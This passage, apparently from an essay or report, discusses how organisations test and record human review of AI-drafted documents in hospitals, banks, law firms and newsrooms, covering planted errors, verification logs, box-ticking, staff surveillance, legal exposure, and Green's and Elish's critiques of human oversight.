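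Researchers have since applied the method to AI-drafted text, as Biro and colleagues did with replies to patients. Without planted errors, a hospital's evidence would usually be the replies physicians sent and their favourable opinions of the drafts.

Biro and colleagues ran a simulation, so no patient could receive a faulty reply. In live work, somebody has to make sure that every planted error is removed. The drafting software can block release of a test document until a second person has restored the original, and the record should show that this happened. Some live work is too risky for planted errors even with this block. A hospital should use invented patients or copies of old notes, since a wrong dose that reached a real chart could injure someone. A bank can add errors to copies of narratives for alerts it has already investigated. A law firm can test drafts that have no filing deadline,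 because an invented case that reached a court would be a false citation even if it was planted as a test.

### Box-ticking

The most common objection to a verification record is that people will fill it in without doing the work, and in some offices they certainly will. A physician who signs notes unread can also tick "medication checked" without checking it.

Better design reduces false entries but does not eliminate them. A field that asks for a page number or a time in a recording is harder to fill in falsely than a tick box, and a reviewer who invents a page number leaves evidence of having done so. Random rechecks give reviewers a reason to be accurate. Software should never fill in the "result" field by default, and an AI system that drafts a document should not also draft the record of how that document was verified.

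A long form can also do harm by taking time away from checking. If a reviewer has ten minutes for a draft and the form takes four, the form has to be very useful to justify the lost checking time. An employer could test this by giving half its reviewers the long form and half a short one, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches. If the long form doesn't help reviewers catch more errors, its only value is the evidence it leaves.

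### Surveillance

A detailed log shows an employer how long each employee spent on every source. A manager might use it to push people to work faster, which would defeat its purpose. Planted errors involve some deception, and staff who discover them without warning may reasonably feel their employer is trying to trap them.

Employers should tell staff that planted errors exist, though not where, and agree in advance how they will use the results. It is statistically sounder to report results for a team than to rank its members. If one reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors and a colleague catches 17, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it would be unfair to base a bonus or a warning on it.

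A record of sources could also expose someone who spoke to a journalist in confidence. An editor can enter a code for the source and keep the name elsewhere, where very few people can see it. The Scandinavian unions' worry about state oversight is more serious when a regulator can demand the log than when it stays in the newsroom.

### Legal exposure

Lawyers may advise clients not to keep records that an opponent could later obtain. If the pool opened in 1984, the editor's log would show that she published the date without checking it. A log showing that a physician noticed a wrong dose and signed anyway would be far more damaging.

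An organisation without records has trouble proving that it checked anything. For US lawyers, a log of the authorities they opened is direct evidence of the inquiry that Rule 11 requires. In the Kansas case, a log would also have let the four co-signers see that nobody had opened the cited cases.

A truthful record probably helps careful organisations and hurts careless ones, which gives courts and regulators a good reason to want one and explains why some firms will resist. Firms can limit the risk of keeping one by writing factual entries without speculation and setting a retention period long enough to cover likely complaints. They should take legal advice on confidentiality before starting, since deleting a record after a dispute has begun may be worse than never having kept it.

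### Whether oversight protects the tool

Ben Green (2022) raises a deeper objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also found that, by giving the impression of a safeguard, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without dealing with the underlying problems.

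Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

Trials largely support his first point, but reviewers do catch some errors, so "unable" is too strong for many kinds of drafting, especially when reviewers have a source to check against. His second point is harder to measure, but it fits Ontario's purchase of AI scribes. Accuracy counted for little in that purchase, and a minister answered the auditors by saying that doctors have the final say. Ontario relied on the promise of human review instead of a better tool.

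The reviewer can then take the blame for the system's failures, as Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, except that the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, rather than the driver. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of these accidents stressed the operators' mistakes, although the design of the automated systems had limited what the operators could understand and control.

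A verification record could make this worse, because it attaches a name to every error. Suppose a newsroom gives an editor nine minutes per story and no access to recordings. If an invented quotation gets through, the company can point to her signed approval in the record. Elish's argument is less persuasive for a lawyer who had the time and the database but never opened the cases, because that lawyer had real control and would be evading responsibility by blaming the software.

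To tell these situations apart, the record should cover the employer as well as the reviewer. It should show how much time the reviewer had, how many drafts they handled that day and which sources were unavailable. The employer should also document who chose the tool, what tests it had passed and what share of planted errors reviewers caught.

The bank has to use those results when it makes decisions about the tool. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors in news summaries but only 3 of 20 in alert narratives, sending the analysts on another course may achieve little. The bank may have to give them more time per alert, require them to open the transactions before the narrative appears, or stop using the tool for that task. An organisation that measures a low catch rate and changes nothing has strong evidence that its human review does not work, and little excuse for blaming the next error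 on the analyst who signed.
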